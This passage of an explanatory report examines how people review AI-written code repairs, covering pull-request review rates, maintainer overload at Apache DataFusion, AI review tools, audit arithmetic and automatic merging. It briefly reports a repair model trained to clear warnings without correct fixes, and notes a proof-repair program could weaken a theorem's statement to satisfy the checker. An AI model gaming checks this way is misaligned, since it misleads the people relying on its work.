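| Choose a repair after reading a log of an agent's failure | 4.4 minutes | One beginner, 60 failures |
| Edit an automatically written medical note | 4.5 minutes | Clinicians in simulations |
| Fix a Java bug, given a correct machine-made patch | 19.6 minutes | 40 students |
| Fix a Java bug, given a wrong machine-made patch | 23.5 minutes | 40 students |

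The Java times include writing and submitting a fix, so a maintainer who knows the code would probably need less time to approve or reject a small patch. But many pull requests are much larger than these patches. Twenty minutes is a reasonable figure only for rough calculations.

### Who reviews agent-written pull requests?

Most agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had review comments only from AI agents, and 16% had at least one comment from a person. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check.

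Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer can read a patch and merge it without writing anything, so a change with no comments may still have been reviewed. Their count of human reviews also includes remarks as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which don't prove that the reviewer read the change carefully.

The 16% also depends on which projects use agents. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in about the same share of agent-written ones (30.1%) as human-written ones (30.8%). But people were more likely to share the reviewing with AI when an agent had written the code. Among pull requests with a recorded review, 25% of the human-written ones had comments only from people, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones.

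Projects have also begun to review more of the agent-written pull requests they merge. Duma and colleagues used a collection of pull requests first published in 2025, while *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* follows project histories into 2026. In those histories, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written ones.

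Often, though, the only human reviewer is the person who ran the agent. This was true of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in the same analysis, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if she counts as an author checking her own work. Both views are defensible, because she didn't write the code but did choose the task and wants it finished.

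A small number of heavy users may account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that had no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over the study period, even on code with no trace of AI.

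Contributors who don't know the code well don't always get the extra scrutiny they should. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people made changes with an AI, maintainers approved those from contributors with little ownership of the code faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. For changes made without AI, contributors with no ownership waited longer.

Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code in Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). If a human-written patch takes two rounds on average, that increase amounts to about one extra round for every four patches. Each extra round interrupts both the reviewer and the contributor.

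Studies disagree on whether agent-written pull requests attract more discussion than human-written ones, and on how much faster they merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that they attracted less discussion and merged several times faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they attracted more comments and merged faster, but both differences were negligible. Faster merging could mean that agents get easier tasks, or that reviewers read their work less carefully.

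### Apache DataFusion

Pull requests to Apache DataFusion have arrived faster than reviewers could handle them, and the backlog grew from about 300 open pull requests in summer 2026 to 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. Lamb, who reviews for the project, thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking.

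One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. At 20 minutes each, they would take a maintainer four hours to review. Reading all 500 open pull requests once at that rate would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and new ones would arrive in the meantime.

Changes can also wait in a queue for tests. DataFusion used to run every contributor's tests on capacity provided by the Apache Software Foundation. Jobs there normally started within a minute or two, but on some days in the fall they took more than seven hours to start.

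Some of the patches created more work after they were merged. Several contributors sent fixes for how DataFusion plans subqueries (queries nested inside other queries), each adding a special case for one kind of query. Each fix led to new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are now working on a design that handles the general case.

Lamb used to review every contributor's pull request properly, because the effort of opening one was evidence of commitment. He found it "deeply demotivating" when there were too many to keep doing this.

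### Is this typical?

Other projects report the same pressure. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), based on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, reports that one in four incoming pull requests is low-quality AI output. The foundation's press release, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, puts the share at 31% in large projects. It also reports that 59% of maintainers see growing contributions, rising to 69% in large projects. Carter's blog post, which has the same title as the report, adds that 64% of maintainers of large projects think AI-assisted contributions have lengthened review cycles.

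The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that it is an estimate from 111 respondents, not a count. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social channels, and through those of partners, including Red Hat, which sponsored the report. Maintainers with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. Still, Rahman and colleagues recruited differently, mostly by emailing developers found through public code projects, and 78% of their 239 respondents also reported more pull requests to review.

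In a survey reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), users estimated that writing code with AI takes about half as long and reviewing it takes over 40% less time. Even if both estimates are right, the total review load can grow. If contributors spend as many hours coding as before, and each patch takes 48% of the old time, they will produce about 2.1 times as many patches. If each review takes 60% of the old time, reviewers will need 25% more hours than before.

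De Icaza describes a much happier experience with SwiftTerm, his terminal library, now that the AI fixes he receives are roughly right. He used to get bug reports and fix the bugs only when he had a free evening. Now users send him a patch with the report. Even if the patch needs work, it shows him that somebody ran into a real problem and gives him a place to start.

De Icaza's account and Lamb's are compatible. De Icaza makes the final decisions for one library, and he acknowledges that his approach would be hard to scale to projects where a few maintainers are already overloaded. Carter likewise observes that solo developers and small teams often benefit immediately, while the pressure grows on large, well-known projects. Even if the share of a project's incoming patches that are correct rises from 40% to 80%, a maintainer who can't tell which ones are correct still has to read them all.

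### Submission limits

DataFusion now allows contributors without write access only three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. These contributors have to choose their most important changes, which helps the maintainers decide what to read. The project also declines pull requests from agents that work without meaningful human oversight. It uses a script to identify prolific contributors who probably put little effort into each change. It closes their pull requests sooner if they don't answer comments or paste in unedited replies from an agent.

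The backlog was still growing in December. One reason may be that the limit applies to each account but doesn't cap the number of accounts. Two hundred new contributors with three pull requests each could add 600 to the queue without breaking the rule.

DataFusion had more success moving the tests to each contributor's own copy of the project, where they use the contributor's GitHub allowance. The person who opens a pull request now supplies part of the computing resources it requires, and the delay on the main project has dropped from hours to minutes.

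Lamb also asks for changes much more often. One pull request began with more than 1,200 changed lines of tests and code, and the version he merged had 191. Requesting changes shifts work back to the contributor and leaves less code for later maintainers to read, but it takes several rounds of review.

Limits and quick closures are hardest on newcomers. A newcomer with four good fixes has to hold one back, while a regular contributor with write access doesn't. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that one-time contributors now get their changes merged 18% less often than they otherwise would have, according to the researchers' model. If the rate would have been 50%, it is now about 41%. Some of that drop may be deserved, because one-time contributors may be sending worse patches than before.

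Turning such people away loses little code immediately. An earlier study cited in the same paper found that casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of the commits (individual recorded changes). The larger risk is losing future maintainers. In another study, about 30% of surveyed people whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them. Contributors may also get less help now. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, reviewers ranked eight activities from most to least time-consuming, and writing feedback fell from an average position of about 5.3 for human-written changes to 6.1 for AI-written ones.

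A fairer filter would be based on what the newcomer does in the current pull request. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves for the reviewer to supply. Their respondents cared more about a newcomer's visible participation in the review than about the reputation on her profile. Someone with no history can still keep a change small, explain why it is needed, show how she tested it and answer questions herself.

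### Disclosure rules

An honest contributor can comply with a disclosure rule by adding one line of text. The Linux kernel project, for example, asks for a line that names the AI tool and model. Among the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, 118 had a policy on AI, according to a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, and about half of those policies required disclosure.

The contributors who create the most review work often ignore rules about disclosing AI use. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, contributors had disclosed AI use in 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop, including 1% where they did so only after a maintainer asked. In the Linux Foundation survey, about one in five contributors never disclose their AI use, and a quarter of projects have no way to check.

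Disclosing AI use can also backfire if a project rejects the change for that reason. De Icaza sent the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already tested in its own product, disclosing how he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI policy, though it might have merged the same patch from a contributor who hadn't disclosed using AI. The fix was one of 60 to 80 improvements that his team now keeps in a private copy. His team lost little, because AI makes a private copy easy to maintain, but Godot's other users went without a fix that may well have been correct.

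The slop study shows how hard it is to count the good repairs lost this way. Maintainers usually closed the flagged pull requests within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give ranged from failed builds, which are evidence about the patch, to "looks AI to me", which is only a guess about where the patch came from.

### A model as the first reviewer

De Icaza runs review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on each pull request before reading it line by line. He reports that they find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He pays for the tools himself, because casual contributors may not have access to the best models. About three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey also use AI to help vet contributions.

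There is less evidence that AI review reduces maintainers' total work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers of Python projects who adopted Copilot Reviewer, an AI review tool that GitHub introduced in 2025, with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each, or roughly 25% more comments in total. Some of these comments may be Copilot's own, but a maintainer still has to read them.

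Part of the increase was temporary. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's level, while pull requests from bots kept growing. Compared with pull requests Copilot hadn't reviewed, the human-submitted ones it reviewed were 4% more likely to merge at any given moment, and the bot-submitted ones it reviewed were 21.5% less likely.

These results don't settle the question for automated repair. Most of the bots followed fixed rules for routine tasks, and AI agents' accounts contributed only 1.7% of the pull requests. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work. But the results are consistent with people submitting more when they expect quick feedback.

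A model's review can also replace a person's. Lamb complains that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes because a coding agent approved them. Since models make many of the same mistakes, an agent's approval adds less assurance than a second person's would. Filtering out weak patches before anyone sees them saves reviewers more reading, but Google's strictest filter also discarded about two thirds of the fixes.

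### Paid review time

Maintainers often review changes without pay. According to the undated blog post *is ai killing open source software*, 60% of maintainers are unpaid and 44% cite burnout. In large projects, maintainers' top concern about AI-assisted work is now burnout (63%), slightly ahead of the quality of contributions (60%).

At $100 an hour, one reading of DataFusion's 500 open pull requests would cost about $16,700. A company that depends on the software could afford that, but the money would help only if it paid for reviewers who understand the system, and Lamb considers them the scarce resource. The already overloaded maintainers would first have to train any new reviewers. No other remedy fully avoids this problem, but paid review at least compensates the reviewers. No study comparable to the Copilot study has tested paid review.

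Paying for submissions can encourage people to send bad ones. The data-transfer tool curl offered rewards for reports of security bugs, but ended them in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-generated reports, as Xu and colleagues recount. By April, project lead Daniel Stenberg said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was getting more and more good ones, almost all made with AI's help. Better models probably contributed, but ending the rewards also removed a reason to send bad reports, so it is hard to know how much each helped.

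### Human input in data cleaning

In data repair, a person can often do her part before the program runs. *TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the input that five cleaning systems need for each table. The last column shows the average of the F1 scores reported for six test tables.

| System | What a person provides | Time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoon | Nothing | None | 0.11 |
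| IterClean | Correct values for 5 rows | 2–5 minutes | 0.30 |
| Baran | Correct values for 20 rows | 5–10 minutes | 0.65 |
| HoloClean | About 5 to 10 rules | 1–2 hours | 0.17 |
| TabClean | Correct values for 110 to 369 rows | 1–2 hours | 0.91 |

Reviewing a row in TabClean, which Wang and colleagues built, takes about 20 to 40 seconds by a rough estimate. Reviewing a patch takes far longer.

More human time doesn't guarantee a better result. HoloClean needs as much human time as TabClean but did well only on the hospital table. It picks each repair from a list of candidate values, and on the other five tables the right value was on that list for fewer than 20% of the errors. An expert's rules can show that a flight time is wrong, but HoloClean can't correct it if the right time isn't among the candidates.

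TabClean uses the labeled rows to write and test a program that cleans the whole table. The program changes a value only if the labeled rows or patterns in the table support the change. It leaves other errors alone, and the system can mark them for a person.

Whether an hour or two of labeling is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the table. The tax table has 200,000 rows and about 121,000 wrong values. TabClean repaired 98% of the errors and Baran 73%, so TabClean fixed about 30,000 more values for roughly 80 extra minutes of a person's time. Baran also took 89.8 hours to run, compared with 4.4 minutes for TabClean. On the hospital table, which has only 1,000 rows and 509 errors, IterClean repaired 91% with a few minutes of labeling, and TabClean repaired 77%.

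The labels can also save time later, because the same program can clean new batches with the same columns. If IterClean needed 3.5 minutes of new labeling for every batch, and TabClean needed 90 minutes once, TabClean would take less total human time from the 26th batch on. But an owner who labels rows from a flawed source, like the one with garbled dates for medical articles, would get the same wrong values in every batch, so it is worth having someone check the labels before the program runs again.

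## What does review show about a model's limits?

A team can learn about the model that proposed a repair from each review decision, if someone records enough detail. A useful record has five parts, shown here for the triangle bug.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | The function returns 2 for sides 2, 2, 2 and should return 1 |
| Proposal | `b == c` |
| Verdict | Rejected |
| Reason | It returns 1 for sides 3, 2, 2, because the patch never checks `a` |
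| Correction | Add `a == b`, and add a test for 3, 2, 2 |

A team that sees only the verdict knows that the reviewer didn't want the patch, but not why. If the reviewer also gives a reason, the team can group this patch with others that drop part of a condition, much as the allergy study grouped its failures into excess edits, invented changes and failures to choose.

Developers' corrections to a model's fix can easily go unrecorded. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at ByteDance that repairs lint errors, which are bad coding patterns that an automatic scanner flags. Developers could click a button to adopt a fix, but most preferred to change the code in their own editors, so the clicks recorded very little. The team began comparing each suggestion with the code the developer eventually submitted, and counted it as adopted only if that code contained all of it.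 This measure treats a suggestion that needed one small correction as a failure, so the difference between the suggested and submitted code is worth keeping too.

### What reviewers comment on

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) analyzes 19,450 comments on specific lines of code in 3,177 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of such pull requests on GitHub. Software clustered the comments by vocabulary, ChatGPT helped combine the clusters into 12 themes, and Gemma 3, a small open model, labeled the comments by theme. It produced usable labels for 19,007 comments, and its labels matched a person's on 79% of the 571 comments that both had labeled.

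| Theme | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Features, logic and functional correctness | 38.5% |
| Simplifying or restructuring code | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing a change | 10% |
| Tests | about 5% |
| Dependencies and imports | 3.3% |
| Security | 2.9% |
| Build and configuration | 2.5% |
| Performance | about 1% |
| Automated build and release workflows | 0.6% |
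| Command-line tools | under 1% |

These themes group comments by subject, but a team that wants to improve a repair program needs to know what caused its mistakes. The largest theme, with 38.5% of the comments, covers every kind of comment about logic and features, so some of those comments may not have reported a bug. To act on this theme, the team would have to split it into causes such as a misread bug report, a missed input or an edit in the wrong place.

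Some themes were more common in rejected pull requests than in accepted ones. For example, security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of accepted ones. Maintainers still accepted 62 of the 89 pull requests where security was the main theme (about 70%), compared with 81% overall. Haider and Zimmermann didn't correct for testing many themes at once, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

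Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that the study also has no human baseline. Older research that Farrag cites found that most defects caught in review affect how easy the code is to understand and change, and few affect what it does. So a long list of comments about structure and style may be typical of code review in general rather than evidence of the model's limits.

In Farrag's results, reviewers named existing code outside the change in 6.5% of their comments on agent-written pull requests, for example to point out a function the agent could have used. They did this more often in larger repositories. Comments on human-written pull requests in many of the same repositories showed a similar pattern, so agents seeing only part of a large codebase may not explain the increase.

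### Why maintainers reject pull requests

Rejections are an imperfect record of a model's failures because many have other causes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent-written pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as being a duplicate or having been inactive for a long time. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

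Missing reasons are not peculiar to AI. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), 69.0% of rejected agent-written pull requests had no explanation, but neither did 62.4% of rejected human-written ones. Two other teams looked only at bug fixes: Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, and Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*

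| Study | Rejected agent-written pull requests | No reason found | Fault in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 of all kinds | 69.0% | 1.1% introduced bugs or broke compatibility |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes | 49.3% | 5.6% wrong or incomplete, 6.9% failed builds or tests |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 of all kinds | 33.1% | 35.7% clear failures, including failed tests |
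| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 4.0% | 15.3% wrong or incomplete, 18.1% failed tests |

All four samples come from AIDev, yet the share without a reason ranges from 4% to 69%. The samples differ because Peralta and colleagues kept only pull requests with at least one human comment, and Abujadallah and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex. The teams also classified silence differently. Alam and colleagues had separate categories for pull requests that nobody reviewed (4.6%) and reviews that stopped halfway (5.5%). They also followed links to other pull requests and found that 22.1% of the fixes had been passed over in favor of another fix for the same bug.

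Other samples also have large gaps. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found no explanation for 38.8% of rejections, and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 38% of 600 rejections to reviewers abandoning the pull request. None of these percentages can be used as a model's error rate.

Even a rejection with a clear reason may reveal a fault in the request. In a March 2026 account of ten months with GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Microsoft's .NET team describes an issue requesting that certain odd search patterns be made invalid. The agent made the change cleanly but had to alter existing tests. The reviewer realized from those tests that the old behavior was deliberate, so he closed both the pull request and the issue. In a log of verdicts, this would appear as a failed repair, although the agent had made the requested change.

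### Do later repairs improve?

A team can turn a rejection into a constraint on future repairs. At ByteDance, BitsAI-Fix once fixed a possible number overflow but also reworded error messages and added unnecessary return statements. The developer rejected the patch, and the team then limited edits to the places named in the warning. Li and colleagues don't report how much this restriction helped by itself.

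Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *TellOnce*, which turns users' corrections into automatic checks. They collected cases in which users had corrected coding agents, then gave six models 19 later tasks with 29 points where an earlier correction applied. Without a reminder, the models followed the corrections 31.6% of the time. Putting the corrections in the prompt as written rules raised this to 55.0%, and checking the work against each applicable rule raised it to 70.1%.

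Following corrections didn't make the models much better at their tasks. In a longer test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated every applicable preference without memory and 39% of them with TellOnce, but its task score rose only from 77.8 to 78.5. On a separate set of coding tasks, work quality improved slightly. Many of the corrections concerned working habits, such as deleting temporary files, so following them was unlikely to improve correctness much.

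Changing the prompt is the easiest way to use review records. The .NET team started with no written instructions for its agent, and 38.1% of the agent's decided pull requests merged. After the first round of changes, 69% did. But the team had also given the agent access to the packages it needed to build the code, so the increase can't be attributed to the instructions alone. The team later added instructions in response to repeated mistakes. For example, it told the agent not to expose a library's internal functions just to test them. The team reports that this became much less common but gives no figure.

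GitHub (2026) ran a controlled comparison to test whether saved lessons help its Copilot coding agent. Copilot agents save short lessons as they work, each with a reason and links to the supporting lines of code, and later agents see them in their prompts. With the lessons, 90% of the coding agent's pull requests merged, compared with 83% without them. The agents write the lessons themselves and draw on more than reviewers' verdicts, so the result supports keeping records in general. Merging also doesn't prove that a change was correct.

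Review records can also show when a system should abstain. Google's abstention step, whose guidelines came from 50 bugs, nearly doubled the success rate on its test bugs. The .NET team's records suggest similar rules. About 85% of pull requests that removed old code merged, compared with 69% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. The team learned which tasks suited the agent, and the overall merge rate rose from 42% in the first month to about 71%. However, choosing easier tasks raises the merge rate even if the repairs get no better.

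An AI reviewer might learn when not to comment in the same way. Lin, Liang and Thongtanunam (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit and found that developers rejected 56.3% of them. Their best methods predicted rejection with an F1 score of up to 76%. If that score refers to the rejected comments, predicting rejection every time would already give about 72%, so the improvement would be small. The study only predicted rejections, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer that made fewer comments would be more useful.

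Finally, human review can supply training data. BitsAI-Fix was first trained on about 16,000 partly synthetic examples, with a reward that depended on whether a patch compiled and cleared the warning. This encouraged patches that cleared the warning without being correct. The team therefore added about 4,000 examples from users, for which the reward was 0.3 for compiling plus up to 0.7 for resembling the code the developer had accepted. During several weeks of retraining on user feedback, the share of live fixes that senior engineers judged correct rose from 73.7% to 84.8%. The team didn't run a parallel version without the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from other changes.

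One part of the training, a penalty of 0.1 for each unnecessary edit, was tested in a direct comparison. It cut the share of repairs with unnecessary edits from 7.6% to 1.7%, while accuracy stayed at about 84% to 85%. The developer had objected to unnecessary edits in the overflow patch, so a complaint like his can be turned into a penalty that the model learns from.

### The repairs nobody reviewed

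Suppose a filter flags 50 of 1,000 repairs and the reviewer finds that 8 of the 50 are wrong. The error rate in her log is 16%, and it would be the same whether the other 950 contained 2 wrong repairs or 200.

The log also depends on the filter. If the filter flags large patches, the log will contain mostly mistakes in large patches, and the team may conclude that size is the model's main weakness. If the team changes the filter, the recorded mistakes will change even though the model hasn't.

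Public records have the same problem. Haider and Zimmermann studied only 3,177 of the 33,596 pull requests in that part of AIDev, because most had no comments on particular lines. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback on 79.1% of the 364 merged pull requests they examined. The .NET team later reverted only 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes, a similar rate to other changes, but people revert only the mistakes they notice.

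The remedy is to audit a random sample of the repairs that the filter didn't flag. If a share *p* of them is wrong, the chance that 300 random picks contain no wrong repair is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If 1% of repairs are wrong, the chance that an audit of 300 finds no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean audit would be unlikely if the true rate were 1% or more, so the team can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so lowering it to 0.2% takes about 1,500 clean cases. If the auditor finds one wrong repair among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

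The same arithmetic applies to small studies. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that turned accepted review comments into written rules for its agents, each linked to the comment behind it. None of the nine kinds of mistake it tracked recurred in 74 later exposures. Even if those exposures were independent, the recurrence rate could be as high as 4%. But they came from only 11 working sessions, each counted once for every rule already in force, so they weren't independent. The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how often the mistakes would have recurred without the rules.

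An audit's upper limit on the error rate applies to the average repair, and the rate for a rare type can be much higher. If 5% of the unflagged repairs fix data races, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 rules out only error rates above about 18% for data-race repairs, so a team that worries about data races should sample them separately.

The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every wrong repair. If she catches 70%, the limit after a clean audit of 300 repairs is about 1.4%. If she catches a third, as in the Java experiment, it is about 3%. If she can't recognize a certain kind of mistake, the audit gives no information about it. Independent readers also disagree a lot. The two people who classified the 306 rejections in Abujadallah and colleagues' study disagreed on 93 of them, and a third person settled those cases.

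An auditor should therefore have more time and evidence than an ordinary reviewer, including extra tests and any bug reports filed since the repair. A team can estimate the auditor's catch rate by mixing in some repairs it knows are wrong. At 15 minutes each, 300 audits would take 75 hours.

### Preferences and outdated findings

Reviewers' preferences can be mistaken for model errors. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 44% of reviewers said they would block an AI-written change over an unresolved doubt, but only 19% would block a human-written one. If reviewers act as they say, they would reject identical patches more often when the patches are labeled as AI-written, which would make the model look worse than it is. Reviewers may also reject a correct change because of what Rahman and colleagues call reviewability debt, for instance if nobody has agreed to maintain it.

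A preference does more harm once it becomes a rule or a training example, because it then affects every later repair. Google's model-written rubrics often contained unnecessary requirements, and human comments can also produce rules that are too broad. In Aggarwal and Ghalaty's project, one rule required agents to close every resource of a certain type after use, and a later rule prohibited closing one particular kind. The framework's documented behavior settled that conflict, but documentation can't settle a disagreement about taste. Records should therefore distinguish changes that a test shows are wrong from changes the reviewer would have made differently.

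Findings about a model's limits also go out of date. According to Nakashima and colleagues, AIDev covers pull requests created between January and August 2025, so the studies based on it describe agents that are more than a year old. The .NET team at first made its agent spend about 20 minutes building the whole codebase before every task, because otherwise the agent often ran out of time. By January 2026 the agent had improved enough that the team dropped this step.

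Before relying on a stored lesson, a Copilot agent checks the lines it cites in case the code has changed. According to a separate GitHub (2026) announcement, lessons also expire after 28 days. Audit results need the same caution when the model changes, because 300 clean repairs by the old model don't establish an upper limit on the new one's error rate. Abstention rules are especially likely to stay in place after they are no longer needed, since a system that never attempts performance fixes produces no evidence that it has become good at them. To get that evidence, the team has to let each new model try some of the cases the old one skipped.

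## Which repairs can be applied without a person checking each one?

It makes sense to apply a repair without review when the chance that it is wrong is low compared with the damage it could do. Four conditions make this more likely:

1. The automatic check covers what matters.
2. The change is easy to undo.
3. A failure would be small, and somebody would notice it soon.
4. The team has measured how often repairs of the same kind are wrong.

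A good check lowers the chance of error, and the team can use a measured record to see how low that chance is. The team can limit the damage from an error if it can notice failures quickly and undo the change. Each repair in the table could meet the other three conditions and still fail the one listed.

| Repair | Condition it fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| `b == c` in the triangle function | The check covers what matters | The two tests don't include sides 3, 2, 2 |
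| Merging two customer accounts that look like duplicates and erasing the originals | Easy to undo | If they belonged to two people, nobody can separate their orders again |
| Removing an allergy from a patient's record after a negative test | Small failure, noticed soon | The next doctor gets no warning and doesn't know that one is missing |
| A small patch to a settings page by a new model | Measured record | The team has no data on how often this model is wrong |

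The allergy repair can cause harm that restoring the entry would not undo. Suppose the program removes an allergy only if a later test found no reaction. Suppose also that 300 audited removals were all correct and that one click restores an entry. A removal could still be wrong, and the patient might take the drug and have a reaction before anyone restores the entry.

The missing record for the settings page is less worrying. If a mistake there really is small and easy to reverse, the team can apply the patches and build up a record as it goes.

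Building a track record takes many more audits when mistakes are expensive. The table uses the same reviewer and $25 review cost as the earlier example. It gives the highest error rate at which skipping review is still cheaper, and the number of error-free audits needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher. The auditor is assumed to catch every error and take 15 minutes per repair.

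| Loss from a wrong repair | Highest acceptable chance of error | Clean audits needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 40% | 6 | 1.5 |
| $2,000 | 2.1% | 139 | 35 |
| $100,000 | 0.04% | about 7,000 | about 1,750 |

Few teams could do 7,000 audits, so reducing the possible loss is more practical for dangerous repairs. If a team releases a change to 1% of users first, and any failure becomes obvious there, the possible loss falls from $100,000 to $1,000, and 69 clean audits are enough.

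### Proofs that a computer checks

The first condition comes closest to holding fully for mathematical proofs written in a language such as Lean. The author writes a statement and a proof, and a program called a checker confirms that each step follows. A proof can stop working when somebody changes a definition or updates a library. A repair program then tries new steps until the checker accepts the proof.

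A proof covers every case its statement describes, while tests cover only some inputs. If the proof checker accepts a repaired proof, nobody has to read the repaired steps to know that the statement holds, unless the checker has a bug. The repair program's success rate hardly matters, because the checker rejects failed attempts even if they make up 99% of the total.

But the checker can't determine whether the statement is the one people wanted. Suppose a team has proved that the triangle function returns 1 exactly when all three sides are positive and equal, and then somebody rewrites the function and the proof breaks. The repair program could find a new proof of the same statement, or it could weaken the statement to "whenever the function returns 1, the sides are equal" and prove that instead. The weaker statement would be true even if the function never returned 1.

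The team can therefore apply a repair unread if it changes only the steps of the proof. A person should look at any repair that changes the statement, a definition it relies on, or the axioms, the assumptions the proof may use without proving them. A script can enforce this rule, but it also has to reject `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part of a proof that Lean accepts with a warning.

Most repairs have no formal statement to prove, and writing one takes skill. A proof also can't establish some facts, such as whether a patient is allergic to an ingredient.

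### Facebook's SapFix

In 2018 Facebook began testing SapFix, a program that repaired crashes in its apps. For simple bugs, it reverted the change that had caused the crash, according to Packt's *Debugging code is drudgery*. For harder bugs, it used templates engineers had written from past fixes. If those failed, it made small edits to the code until one worked. It tested the candidate fixes before engineers saw them.

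SapFix produced 165 patches for 57 crashes in a 90-day pilot, according to ByteByteGo's *Fixing Bugs Automatically at Meta Scale*. It applied none of them by itself. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes engineers as "always in the loop" to confirm whether a fix should go out.

That was sensible if, as Eladawy and colleagues report, Facebook's developers judged only 48% of SapFix's patches to be correct. Reverts come closest to meeting the four conditions because they restore code that has already run in the live app. But a revert also removes whatever the change was meant to add, so an engineer may prefer to keep the feature and fix the bug.

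### Automatic dependency updates

Teams are more willing to skip review when they update dependencies, the outside libraries that their software uses. An update is a repair if it fixes a bug or a security hole, but many updates are routine. Renovate, a tool that checks for new versions, opens a pull request for each update. By default it does not merge them, according to Renovate's *Configuration options*, but a team can set it to merge some updates automatically.

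Whether a library update can be applied without review usually depends on the version number. A change from 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 is a patch update, which should only fix bugs. Version 2.5.0 would be a minor update, which adds features without breaking existing ones, and 3.0.0 would be a major update, which may break software that uses the library. Renovate's documentation includes a rule that merges patch and minor updates automatically. According to the documentation, most people would want a person to review major updates first.

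However, a version number is only the publisher's promise, and a "patch" can still break things. The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* therefore advises teams to choose a setting based on how much they trust their automatic checks. The more cautious setting merges patch updates and a few other uncontroversial changes. The default since August 10, 2026 also merges minor updates.

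Some teams also wait before updating. The UK Office of the Public Guardian's *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023) proposed ignoring new versions for at least three days in case a release was mistaken, malicious or damaging. Other users may discover the problem during the wait, though this works less well if everybody waits.

Waiting is riskier when the update fixes a security hole, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit software that doesn't have it yet. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that this can now happen without human involvement. One developer's configuration, published at nemunai.re, delays ordinary updates by five days but doesn't delay those prompted by security alerts. This closes known holes faster but gives up the protection a delay offers against a bad release.

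The same configuration merges updates silently if they pass the tests and opens a pull request only if they fail. The developer therefore isn't shown bad updates that pass the tests.

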